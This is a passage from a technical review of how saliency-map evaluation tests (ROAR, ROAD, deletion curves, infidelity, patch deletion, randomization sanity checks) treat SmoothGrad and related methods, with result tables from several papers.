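If ROAR deletes one pixel, the two original maps produce the same mask but their blurred versions produce different ones, so the blurred versions' masks carry more information about which map they came from. Song and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer, in the 2023 version, that an image altered using a processed map cannot hold more information about the explained model than one altered using the original map. The better score for blurred maps may sometimes be justified, because blurring lets a cluster of fairly high pixel values outrank a single stray high one.

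### One rectangle against scattered pixels

Random masks avoid this complication because they contain no information about the model. Song and colleagues ran ROAR with two kinds of random mask on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. One deletes scattered pixels, and the other deletes a single rectangle of the same total area. The table gives accuracy after retraining, in percent.

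| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 |

At 90% removal, the difference is more than 56 points, although neither mask depends on the network or the photograph. Removing a rectangle that covers 30% of the image does more damage than removing scattered pixels that cover 90% of it.

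Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the similarity of neighbouring pixels. When 90% of the pixels are removed at random, about 93% of positions still have a remaining pixel within two rows and two columns. The retrained network therefore receives a coarse version of the whole bird, whereas removing a rectangle leaves no pixels near its middle. Large rectangles also have an advantage because any upright rectangle that covers more than half of an image must include the centre, where photographers usually put the bird.

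Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. They called this emergent behaviour and asked future researchers to explain why it was beneficial. The rectangle result offers a possible answer, because it shows that deleting a solid region can do enormous damage even if nobody has chosen the region.

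Raw accuracies on Birdsnap and CUB-200 are not comparable, because the datasets and the training differ. Hooker and colleagues trained every Birdsnap network from random starting weights, while Song and colleagues started their CUB-200 training from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Scattered removal left 38.12% accuracy on Birdsnap and 61.95% on CUB-200. The random rectangle's 5.33% on CUB-200 therefore doesn't show that it is better than SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, which left 12.40% and 9.23% on Birdsnap at 90% removal.

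Comparing each mask with scattered removal on the same dataset is somewhat safer. With 10% removed, SmoothGrad-Squared lowered accuracy on Birdsnap by 17 points more than scattered removal did, while the rectangle lowered it on CUB-200 by 10 points more. With 30% or more removed, the rectangle had the larger advantage over scattered removal. A small rectangle can easily miss the bird, so SmoothGrad-Squared's lead at 10% suggests that its masks are well placed as well as compact, though placement matters much less at high removal levels.

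The rectangle's position is also unrelated to the class, so unlike a good map, it cannot leak class information, which makes a map look worse under ROAR. SmoothGrad-Squared's score may be improved by the compactness of its masks and worsened by class information leaking through their outlines, but the score reflects only the net effect.

### Blurring nine kinds of map

Song and colleagues next tested whether smoothing also helps maps that depend on a network. They used squared versions of the raw gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, along with SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. The controls were a squared Sobel edge map and a random map. The noise-averaged maps used 15 noisy copies, as in the original ROAR benchmark.

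They processed each map with two simple filters. The Gaussian filter replaces every score with a weighted average of the scores around it, using a standard deviation of one pixel. Max-pooling replaces every score with the largest score in the surrounding 3 by 3 square. They compared the filtered maps with the originals on three datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200) at removal levels of 10%, 30% and 50%.

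Both filters generally improved the ROAR score, and the ROAD results followed the same pattern. The benefit varied with the map, the dataset and the removal level, and was largest on CUB-200. The results were inconclusive for Grad-CAM, probably because its maps come from a coarse inner layer and are already smooth at the scale of the filters.

One of the nine maps was random noise, which contains no information about the network even after blurring. Any gain from blurring that map can therefore only come from gathering the deleted pixels into clumps.

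ROAD's neighbour fill repairs scattered gaps better than large holes, so the test still favours smooth masks. Song and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from the leakage that ROAD was designed to reduce.

Smoothness affects at least one other test. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) reports results for a procedure that learns a mask for each image, with and without a penalty on uneven masks. Both versions did very well when the test inserted pixels into an image. On another score, the saliency metric, the penalty improved the result from 0.32 to 0.15, where lower is better. SmoothGrad and a random map both scored 0.32. But unlike a filter applied to a finished map, the penalty acts while the procedure is still using the network to learn the mask, so it could also have made the mask more informative.

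### Total variation and ROAR accuracy

Total variation measures how uneven a map or mask is by summing the differences between neighbouring values. For a mask of ones and zeros, it is the number of neighbouring pairs in which one pixel is removed and the other kept. In a 100-by-100-pixel image, removing half the pixels at random gives a total variation of about 9,900. Removing the left half gives 100, because only the pairs along the dividing line differ.

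Song and colleagues plotted total variation against accuracy after retraining, using the maps before filtering. They fitted a separate straight line for each dataset and removal level. Accuracy was lower for smoother masks, and total variation explained between 82% and 95% of the variance in accuracy among the maps. Much of the ROAR ranking was therefore predictable from the blockiness of each method's masks alone.

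The sign of the scores can't explain this pattern. Most of the maps were squared, which gave high scores to the strongly negative pixels that Cai and colleagues blame for some odd ROAR results, so those pixels were removed. A similar relationship appears in the 2023 version for maps that had not been squared.

But a strong correlation doesn't show that smoothness alone causes the low accuracy. Each line is fitted to only a handful of points, one for each kind of map. And because an object is a connected region, a method that correctly finds the bird will produce a smoother mask than one that marks pixels all over the photograph. The random rectangle is better evidence that shape has its own effect, because the rectangle's position doesn't depend on the network or the photograph.

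### Why squaring first gives more solid masks

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad can produce solid masks without blending the scores of neighbouring pixels. Suppose each pixel's gradient is normally distributed over the noisy copies, with a mean of zero and a variance of 2 on the object and 1 in the background. Suppose also that the gradients are independent across pixels and copies. A good estimate of the variance would then rank all the object's pixels above the background.

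With 15 noisy copies, SmoothGrad-Squared ranks a randomly chosen object pixel above a randomly chosen background pixel about 90% of the time, and VarGrad does nearly as well. SmoothGrad ranked by absolute value does so only 61% of the time, the same as a single gradient. Its scores are what remains after positive and negative gradients cancel, which varies widely from pixel to pixel. Averaging more copies shrinks the scores everywhere but doesn't improve the ranking. With 100 copies, SmoothGrad is still at 61%, while SmoothGrad-Squared is above 99%.

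Deleting the top-ranked pixels would therefore remove a nearly solid object with SmoothGrad-Squared and a loose scatter of pixels with SmoothGrad. The difference may be smaller in practice, because real gradients do not all average to zero and neighbouring ones are not independent. The example still shows that a smooth mask can result from measuring a property of the network more precisely. But a pixel's gradient variance may not reflect its importance, since VarGrad can give a score of zero to a pixel with a large, steady effect.

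This is also why the data processing inequality does not rule out noise averaging adding information. The inequality covers only processing that has access to nothing but the finished map. Noise averaging uses the network to compute a new gradient for every noisy copy, and these gradients can contain information that is absent from the original map. In the earlier example of the rippled line, no processing of the gradient at zero, which is 6, could recover the line's overall slope of 1, but fifteen more gradients would at least give an estimate of it.

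Song and colleagues show that a better ROAR score is not in itself evidence of more information about the model. SmoothGrad-Squared's score could come from new information, smoother masks, or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

The keep-the-top-pixels test is a partial check because it should put compact maps at a disadvantage. A tenth of the pixels shows less of a photograph when they are in one patch than when they are scattered across it. With only the top 10% kept, SmoothGrad-Squared still beat random pixels by 18 points on Birdsnap and by 5 points on Food-101, and almost tied with them on ImageNet (63.25% compared with 63.60%). VarGrad also beat random pixels on Birdsnap and Food-101 but lost to them by 10 points on ImageNet. The wins suggest that the marked regions are informative, although information leaked by their outlines could have contributed.

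### Controls for the shape of the mask

A fair control would use a random baseline as smooth as the map being tested. An experimenter could blur random noise until its masks had the same total variation as SmoothGrad-Squared's, then delete the same share of pixels and retrain in the same way. A map that marks solid regions may beat scattered random pixels only because of its shape. If it also beats the blurred noise, its regions must be better placed.

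It would also be useful to compare SmoothGrad-Squared with a single gradient map, squared and then blurred to the same total variation. If the blurred map did as well, the extra gradient computations would have brought no benefit that ROAR can detect. Song and colleagues used filters of a fixed width, which made the maps smoother but not equally smooth.

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, uses maps that the same method produced for other images as a control. The test removes pixels, in one version starting with the least important, until the network's answer changes, and records how much of the image's signal has been removed. It then repeats the removal with the other images' maps and subtracts the result. For example, if the answer changes after 60% of the signal is removed using the image's own map, but after 45% using another image's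 map, the map scores the difference, 15 percentage points.

Borrowed maps have similar smoothness and a similar spread of scores, and they share any general tendency to mark the centre. Grabska-Barwińska applied the control to two ImageNet networks without retraining, mainly to compare maps taken from different layers. The control was introduced because, without retraining, scattered deletions create fine patterns that can ruin a network's performance wherever they fall, so a speckled map may look better than it is. ROAR has almost the reverse problem, because retraining lets the network adapt to those patterns, which gives solid masks the advantage.

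The same idea would work for ROAR. After the usual test of SmoothGrad-Squared, the experimenter would give each photograph a mask from another photograph, chosen without regard to class, and retrain again. If accuracy fell nearly as far with the borrowed masks, most of the original score would be due to the masks' shape and usual position. The control would be strict, because only a photograph's own mask can leak its class. It would also discount anything that a method's maps have in common. For example, if a network relied on the centre of every image, perfectly faithful maps would all look alike, and swapping their masks would make no difference.

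As an easier precaution, Song and colleagues suggest reporting total variation next to the ROAR score. They also expect their criticism to apply to every test that alters the input and measures the model's response, but their experiments cover only ROAR and ROAD. The fixed-grid test by Hesse and colleagues is probably an exception, because a smoother map does not change which patches the test deletes, and a narrow blur hardly changes the total score within a large patch.

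## Perturbing the input without retraining

A saliency map should describe one particular network, so many evaluators leave the network unchanged, alter the image and record the network's response. ROAD, the older deletion and insertion tests, the infidelity measure, and tests that delete one region at a time all work this way. On these tests, applying SmoothGrad to the raw gradient improves its scores, though sometimes by a tiny margin. Whether SmoothGrad also improves Integrated Gradients depends on how the test changes the image.

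### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test blanks out pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the network's probability for the class after each step. A good map makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Both tests use the network's response to partly erased images as the ground truth for which pixels matter.

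As in other removal tests without retraining, scattered deletions can make a speckled map look more faithful than it is. Insertion has the opposite bias, because the network can recognise little from scattered pixels. Muzellec and colleagues subtract the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, which may cancel some of this bias.

They scored maps of a ResNet50 on 1,280 ImageNet photographs. They also computed μFidelity, which blanks out random sets of pixels and correlates the resulting fall in the network's score with the sum of the map's scores for those pixels. Higher is better for both measures. The filtered columns show results after they removed fine detail from the gradient.

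| Map | Insertion minus deletion | Same, filtered | μFidelity | Same, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Without filtering, SmoothGrad scores modestly better than the raw gradient on both measures. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad double the raw gradient's score on insertion minus deletion, but they only match SmoothGrad on μFidelity. Their advantage over SmoothGrad therefore appears only when the test removes or adds pixels in ranked order, where the shape of the highlighted region matters.

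### Filtering one gradient instead of averaging many

Any saliency map is a sum of broad and fine waves. FORGrad, a filter from Muzellec and colleagues, removes the waves finer than a cut-off. This blends the gradients of neighbouring pixels in a single image, whereas SmoothGrad averages each pixel's gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

Filtering a single raw gradient raised its score to 0.28, above unfiltered SmoothGrad's 0.23. It took 0.89 seconds per 100 images, compared with 46.6 for SmoothGrad. The score comparison gives the filter an advantage, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off for each method and network to maximise this same score, though on other photographs. SmoothGrad gained more from filtering than the raw gradient did, so averaging had not removed all the fine detail that hurts this score. The two squared variants gained nothing, which fits the earlier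 finding that their masks are already solid.

Smoothing a map can raise its removal score without adding any information about the network, so the gain alone does not show that the discarded speckle was meaningless. Filtering the finished maps instead of the gradients also raised the scores, though by less.

The earlier experiment on predicting score changes provides better evidence. Filtering hardly weakened the gradient's predictions of how the score changes with the image, and even a heavily filtered gradient predicted clearly better than a gradient of zeros, a shuffled gradient or random noise. Most of the gradient's predictive value in that experiment therefore came from its broad structure. Filtering also hardly changes the μFidelity results, which supports this conclusion. But Muzellec and colleagues found that μFidelity favors fine detail even among purely random maps, so the small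 losses after filtering may not mean that any real information disappeared.

### Can these tests recognise a spoiled map?

One way to check a test is to give it maps whose correct order is known. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) replaced growing shares of SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM maps with random noise, at six levels from none to all. A reliable test should rank the six versions from least to most noisy.

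The F-Fidelity paper compares its own test with ordinary deletion and ROAR. The test first trains the network further on images with random parts missing. It does this once for all saliency methods, so the masks cannot leak anything about a particular map. It then removes a random selection of the top-ranked pixels, never more than the share of the image that was missing in the extra training. With a cap of 10%, for example, it removes at most 102 pixels from a 1,024-pixel image, even if the highlighted region covers half the image.

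The table shows rank correlations for the test that removes top-ranked pixels from ResNet inputs. A correlation of −1 means the test put the six maps in the right order, and 1 means it exactly reversed that order.

| Spoiled map and dataset | Ordinary deletion | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
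| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

Ordinary deletion got some SmoothGrad-Squared results wrong and ranked the Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100 almost backwards. Noise breaks up Grad-CAM's solid regions, and scattered deletions may have disrupted the network's predictions more than the loss of the object did. ROAR's reversal is harder to explain, because ROAR usually gives solid masks better scores. Zheng and colleagues suggest leakage or problems with the retraining. Leakage could explain the reversal, since a solid mask can show an object's outline, which noise destroys.

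When the tests instead kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, every test ordered the six maps correctly in all four cases. This supports keep-the-top tests such as KAR, but telling a map from a noisier copy of itself is much easier than comparing two different methods. Zheng and colleagues did not compare SmoothGrad-Squared with its base method, so their results are more useful for judging the tests than for judging noise averaging.

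### Infidelity: predicting the effect of a change

Deletion tests use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, uses the scores themselves as predictions. Write Φ_i for the map's score at pixel i, S for the class score and δ for a random change, with δ_i subtracted from pixel i. Then

infidelity = E[(Σ_i δ_i Φ_i − (S(x) − S(x − δ)))²]

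The sum is the map's predicted drop in the class score, and the bracket after it is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better.

The evaluator has to choose how to change the input, and this choice can determine which map scores better. For the rippled line f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x) from the section on mathematics, the raw gradient at x = 0 is 6 and SmoothGrad is 1. When x increases by 0.1, the squared error in predicting the change in f is 0.25 for the raw gradient and less than 0.00001 for SmoothGrad. When x increases by only 0.001, SmoothGrad's squared error is more than 500 times the raw gradient's.

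Yeh and colleagues work out which map has the lowest infidelity for a given kind of change to the image. For tiny changes to one pixel at a time, it is the raw gradient. For a single jump from the image to a fixed baseline, any map whose scores add up to the difference in output is optimal. Integrated Gradients meets this condition when each score includes the size of its pixel's change. When the change is Gaussian noise, minimising infidelity is the same least-squares problem that Agarwal and colleagues solved for C-LIME, and the best map is SmoothGrad with the same noise level. SmoothGrad will therefore get the best possible score if an evaluator measures infidelity with Gaussian noise at that level.

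Their second measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map when the image moves by at most a distance r:

sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all images y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Lower values mean a more stable map, though not necessarily a more faithful one.

### When smoothing lowers infidelity

It is natural to suspect that averaging buys stability at the expense of faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes this as a tension between the two properties and notes that smoothing can drastically reduce faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing can improve both. Their bound is

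infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original map at nearby images

C₁ is small when the network's response to the change varies much less across nearby images than the size of the errors in those images' original maps. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small when these errors cancel. The bound guarantees an improvement on the nearby average when C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. If C₁ is 0.01, C₂ must be below 0.8, and if C₁ is 0.16, C₂ must be below 0.2.

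The paper states the condition as C₁ ≤ 1/√2, but the proof works only for C₁ below 1/4. At C₁ = 0.5, for example, the bound is negative, and an average of squares can't be negative. The theorem also compares the smoothed map's infidelity with the average infidelity at nearby images, not the infidelity at the image itself, though Yeh and colleagues say that the two are usually close.

The rippled line meets the theorem's conditions for a change of 0.1, because its response is almost the same everywhere while the raw gradient ranges from −4 to 6. For a change of 0.001, the response varies about as much as the gradient, so C₁ is close to 1 and the theorem does not apply.

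Their experiments used 50 images per dataset and 200 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. In one test on MNIST digits, δ replaced the whole image with a noisy blank. In the other tests, it removed random squares, which measured 10 to 30 pixels a side on ImageNet. In the tests with squares, they multiplied the maps by the pixel values, so the raw gradient became gradient × input. They also rescaled every map by the best constant before measuring infidelity, so having smaller values doesn't affect SmoothGrad's score.

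| Dataset and change | Base method | Infidelity, alone | Infidelity, with SmoothGrad | Sensitivity, alone | Sensitivity, with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noisy blank | Raw gradient | 4.12 | 1.84 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, noisy blank | Integrated Gradients | 2.75 | 1.52 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, noisy blank | Guided Backpropagation | 4.13 | 1.84 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, squares | Gradient × input | 15.99 | 13.94 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
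| CIFAR-10, squares | Integrated Gradients | 16.03 | 15.90 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, squares | Gradient × input | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.16 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, squares | Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet, squares | Guided Backpropagation | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 0.41 |

SmoothGrad never made either measure worse. Yeh and colleagues write that it improved both in every case, but their table contains two ties. The improvement in infidelity varied a lot. The map designed to minimise infidelity scored 0.51 on MNIST with the noisy blank, 2.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on ImageNet. On MNIST, SmoothGrad closed 63% of the gap between the raw gradient's score and this minimum. For gradient × input, it closed about 15% of the gap on CIFAR-10 and 5% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, averaging roughly halved sensitivity but hardly changed how well the maps predicted the network's response.

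### Noise in the image or in the weights

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues suggest in *NoiseGrad* (2021) that SmoothGrad does more than average out speckle. They found that noise of 10% to 20% significantly lowers classification accuracy, which means that it pushes some noisy copies of the image across the boundary between classes. SmoothGrad may therefore pick up strong gradients from near that boundary. NoiseGrad, their method, leaves the image unchanged and multiplies each network weight by a random number close to 1. It averages the maps of many altered networks, with enough noise to lower the network's accuracy above chance by about 5%. FusionGrad adds noise to both the image and the weights.

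The main comparison used MNIST digits pasted onto random CIFAR-10 photographs. The backgrounds were unrelated to the digits, so the network had no reason to use them. Bykov and colleagues averaged the results over 256 test images and ignored the sign of the scores. They measured four properties:

- Localization is the share of the top-ranked pixels that fall inside a box around the digit.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between the summed scores of 32 random pixels and the fall in the output when those pixels turn black.
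- Robustness is max-sensitivity, so lower is better.
- Sparseness is the Gini index of the scores, which is high when a few pixels hold most of the total.

| Method | Localization | Faithfulness | Robustness (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
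| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

SmoothGrad moved many more of the top-ranked pixels onto the digit, but it raised the faithfulness correlation by only 0.005. That correlation had a standard deviation of about 0.16 across images. Weight noise did better than image noise on all four measures, although its gain in faithfulness was also small.

The appendix reports similar experiments with other base methods. SmoothGrad raised the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients from 0.343 to 0.351 on the pasted digits but made it slightly less robust. For Gradient SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over random baselines, SmoothGrad left faithfulness at 0.363 and lowered localization from 0.452 to 0.423.

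On ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 and 250 images, SmoothGrad raised the raw gradient's localization score from 0.548 to 0.688 and its faithfulness score from 0.021 to 0.033. These faithfulness scores are all close to zero, possibly because the test blackens only 32 pixels. That is 3% of a 32 by 32 image but less than 0.1% of a 224 by 224 photograph, where it may barely change the network's output and so leave little for any map to predict.

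### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues make a much larger change to the input. In their fixed-grid test, they cut an ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and score a map by the rank correlation between each patch's total saliency and the effect of deleting that patch. The ground truth is the effect of losing one patch while the other 15 remain, so an important patch can appear unimportant if another patch shows the same thing.

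The test requires extra training that deletes one random patch from half of the images, and the same adjusted network is then used for all the saliency methods. For ResNet-50, this training raised accuracy on intact images slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. The adjusted network is similar to the original but not identical. Its probabilities for the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, another standard network.

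They also ran the patch test without the extra training, a 32-step incremental deletion test, and a test on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds whose parts can be removed one by one. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Map | Incremental deletion | One patch, no extra training | One patch, extra training | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
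| with SmoothGrad | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.049 | 0.479 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.264 | 0.174 | 0.111 | 0.523 |
| with SmoothGrad, absolute values | 0.286 | 0.164 | 0.073 | 0.532 |
| with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.395 | 0.168 | 0.075 | 0.519 |

SmoothGrad improves Integrated Gradients on incremental deletion but makes it much worse when the test deletes a single patch. SmoothGrad-Squared has the best incremental score in the table, but on the patch test with extra training it scores less than half as high as plain Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad also raises the incremental score of Gradient × input from 0.124 to 0.188 but lowers its patch score from 0.070 to −0.005, which is no better than chance.

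SmoothGrad also lowers the signed score when the patch test is run without extra training, so unfamiliar images are not the main reason for the split. Hesse and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad makes maps less correct, but the way the test adds up scores offers a narrower explanation. Each patch of a 224 by 224 image contains 3,136 pixels, so adding up their scores already averages out most of the speckle. SmoothGrad can then gain little from removing speckle, but changes the noise makes to the broad pattern can still lower its score. On this reading, the patch test shows that SmoothGrad is worse at dividing importance between large regions. It does not show whether SmoothGrad ranks pixels within a region better, which incremental deletion with small steps could reward.

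Hesse and colleagues did not apply SmoothGrad to the raw gradient, so their result does not contradict the gains that Muzellec's and Bykov's teams found for that method. It is harder to reconcile with the small improvement that Yeh and colleagues measured for gradient × input on ImageNet, where the test also removed whole squares. However, those squares were at most 30 pixels wide, compared with 56 for Hesse's patches, and infidelity, the metric Yeh and colleagues used, measures squared error instead of rank.

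### How much to change and how much noise to add

Another experiment by Hesse and colleagues shows that the size of the change matters. The usual incremental test keeps using the map of the intact photograph, even after most of the pixels have been removed. When they recomputed the map after every step, so that it always described an image close to the next one, signed Integrated Gradients and signed gradient × input overtook their absolute versions. The sign of a score seems to be reliable for small changes to the image, and its magnitude more useful for large ones. SmoothGrad-Squared discards the sign, which may partly explain why it does well when the test deletes most of a photograph and poorly when it deletes a sixteenth.

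The noise level also affects faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues varied the radius of SmoothGrad's noise on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0. Sensitivity kept falling as the radius grew, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, so the most stable maps were not the most faithful. In their main experiments, they used a radius of 0.2, drawing noise uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this is a standard deviation of about 12%, within the range that Smilkov and colleagues had recommended for its visual results.

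The best amount of noise also depends on the network. Yeh and colleagues repeated the MNIST test with squares on a network trained to resist adversarial changes, whose gradients are already smoother. SmoothGrad lowered the infidelity of gradient × input from 2.42 to 1.88 on the ordinary network, but only from 0.36 to 0.35 on the robust one. Hesse and colleagues tested SmoothGrad at only one noise level, which they do not state, so weaker noise might have done less damage in their patch test.

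## Does the map change when the model changes?

Unlike perturbation tests, which change the image, randomization tests keep the image, replace what the network has learned and check whether the saliency map changes. SmoothGrad maps do change, so they depend on the network's weights. But the size of the change is a poor measure of a map's quality, because removing speckle can make the maps of two very different networks look more alike.

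### Random weights and shuffled labels

An edge detector can cleanly outline a bird in a photograph, and the outline might pass for an explanation of the label "bird" even though the detector doesn't use a network. Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests in 2018 to catch saliency methods that behave like edge detectors.

The model-randomization test replaces learned weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomizes the layers in order from output to input and computes a new map after each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. Another version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

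The label-randomization test trains a second network of the same design on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can only memorize the labels, because they have nothing to do with the images. The networks in the experiment reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same map for such a network as for the original network, which was trained on the correct labels, the map can't show what the original network learned about the classes.

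### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the rank correlation of both the signed scores and their absolute values. Suppose four pixels score 4, −3, 2 and −1, and randomizing the weights flips every sign. The rank correlation is then 1 for the absolute values, as if nothing had changed, and −1 for the signed scores.

For ImageNet photographs they added two measures of visual similarity. One compares the directions of local edges in the two maps. The other, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares maps A and B in small windows:

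SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores in the window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first factor is high when the two windows are equally bright on average, and the second is high when their scores rise and fall together. To calibrate the four measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 photographs. Each measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

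Whether a map appears to change can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one smooth map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its counterpart from a fully randomized network, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches in each map was only 0.109, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two maps without negative scores. For example, it is about 0.75 for two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Cosine similarity would therefore be misleading for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which never give negative scores.

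### What happened to the maps

The raw gradient map changed substantially under both weight randomization and label shuffling. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed under weight randomization, whichever layers were randomized. With shuffled labels, they changed visibly but still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Adebayo and colleagues report that SmoothGrad maps, like raw gradient maps, changed substantially when the labels were shuffled, but they name only the raw gradient and Grad-CAM as clear passes. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the SmoothGrad map of a bird changed enough to pass as the weights became random, but it turned into a noisy edge detector rather than complete noise. In the appendix to their 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues plot VarGrad's results for a small network trained on MNIST digits, but they draw no separate conclusion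 about VarGrad.

A simple network shows how edges can appear in a gradient map without any learning. It applies one random 3 by 3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLU units and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. It is constant in uniform areas, where the same units are active around every pixel, and changes at edges, where the pattern of active units changes. In a deep random network, speckle could hide such an outline in the raw gradient map, and averaging could make it visible.

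In a linear model, the raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps change completely when the weights do, but VarGrad would fail the test because it is zero at every pixel whatever the weights are. This is an extreme case, since VarGrad does depend on the weights of a ReLU network.

Passing these tests shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but not that it is correct. A method that ranked pixels in reverse order of importance would pass as easily as one that ranked them correctly, because reversing the rankings in both the original map and the map from the changed model leaves the rank correlation between them the same. Sarpong and Commey describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

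### Why speckle helps a map pass

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using these tests to rank methods. They prove that the expected SSIM between two maps with non-negative covariance is lowest when the covariance is zero. A method that ignored the image and the network and output new random numbers each time would meet this condition and score almost perfectly.

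The same effect can make averaging look harmful. Suppose the maps before and after randomization share an outline with a variance of 1, and each has independent speckle with a variance of 9. If their means are equal and we ignore the constants, SSIM is 2/(10 + 10), or 0.10. Averaging 50 copies of each map with independent speckle would cut the speckle variance to 0.18 and raise SSIM to 2/(1.18 + 1.18), or 0.85. The averaged map would appear far less sensitive to the weights, even though the shared outline is unchanged. Real speckle is not fully independent across copies, so the actual effect is probably smaller.

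The raw gradient still differs from random numbers. Computing it twice on an intact network gives the same map, so its speckle depends on the weights, even if it contains little useful information. The objection therefore doesn't invalidate the pass-or-fail version of the test. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights, but they advise against using the size of the response to rank methods that pass.

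Some recent experimenters have changed how they use the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the cascading test but, partly in response to Binder and colleagues, replaces SSIM with the rank correlation of absolute scores. This doesn't solve the problem of speckle, because Binder and colleagues show that uncorrelated noise also minimizes rank correlation and does equally well on a measure based on squared differences.

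### Randomized networks keep some of their old response

The other objection is that cascading randomization leaves the lower layers intact until late in the process. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. A faithful map should therefore give the lake a low score both before and after the upper layers are randomized.

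Regions that produced high activations in the trained network will also usually dominate the partly random one. For example, two equally large groups of units may feed into the next layer through random weights, with activations in one group at least ten times as high as in the other. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the theorem in the paper implies that the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

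ResNets preserve even more because their skip connections copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a saliency map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

The lowest possible similarity is therefore not the right target. The noisy edges in a randomized network's SmoothGrad map may be accurate, since random filters respond to edges.

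Comparing the randomization test with a perturbation test supports the warning against rankings. Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches and recorded the class probability. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it does much worse than both under randomization. The two kinds of test plainly measure different properties, but this result doesn't prove that Guided Backpropagation is more faithful, because the perturbed images are unnatural, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge.

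### Averaging out the noise inside the test

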